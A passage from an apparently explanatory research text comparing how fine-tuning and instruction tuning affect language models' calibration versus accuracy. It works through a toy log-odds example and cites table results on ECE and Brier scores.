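| *CARE-RFT*: Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO without a penalty | 48.9% → 35.0% | ECE 0.10 → 0.21 | Sampled agreement |
| He and colleagues: RoBERTa on tweets, ordinary versus joint training | 86.2% → 86.5% | ECE 0.10 → 0.01 | Label probability |

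In the first six rows, accuracy fell by no more than 2.6 points, but calibration got worse in all of them. *CARE-RFT* is the only row where both fell sharply, and the lower accuracy there could explain the whole rise in ECE. In the last row, calibration improved with almost no change in accuracy. Damani and colleagues also had a math run that was less accurate but better calibrated on other subjects than the comparison run.

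Calibration may be more fragile than accuracy, so that the same change to the weights damages it more. Or accuracy may be a less sensitive measure, because it depends only on which answer the model ranks first and stays the same when confidence changes but the ranking doesn't.

Suppose a model gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.7 on every question, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If training adds 2 to the log-odds of that answer on every question, the model's confidence rises to 0.945 and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.245, but its accuracy stays at 70%.

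Now suppose that training adds 2 on a random half of the questions and subtracts 2 on the other half, as undirected interference might. On the second half, the model switches to the other answer with a confidence of 0.76 and is right only 30% of the time. ECE rises to 0.35, but accuracy falls to 50%. Of all questions, 35% go from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right.

Released models look much more like the first case. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy hardly changed while its ECE rose by 0.51, and Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually turned only about 7% to 13% of answers from right to wrong. Random interference strong enough to cause such overconfidence should have changed many more answers. The second reading therefore explains more for token probabilities. Confidence moved in the same direction on most questions, a shift that accuracy doesn't measure.

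It would be fairer to compare accuracy with resolution, since both depend on rankings rather than exact probabilities. The results in *BaseCal* allow a partial comparison. On trivia, resolution survived about as well as accuracy usually does, but on MMLU it did not, so the token probabilities there must have changed by more than a uniform shift.

Stated confidence fits the first reading better. A stated percentage is a separate output, and a model can get worse at producing it without changing how it ranks its answers. With FINCH, Qwen3-4B kept its general abilities almost intact, yet its Brier score got worse. This was mostly because its stated percentages changed, though nothing in its training on invented authors had rewarded such changes.
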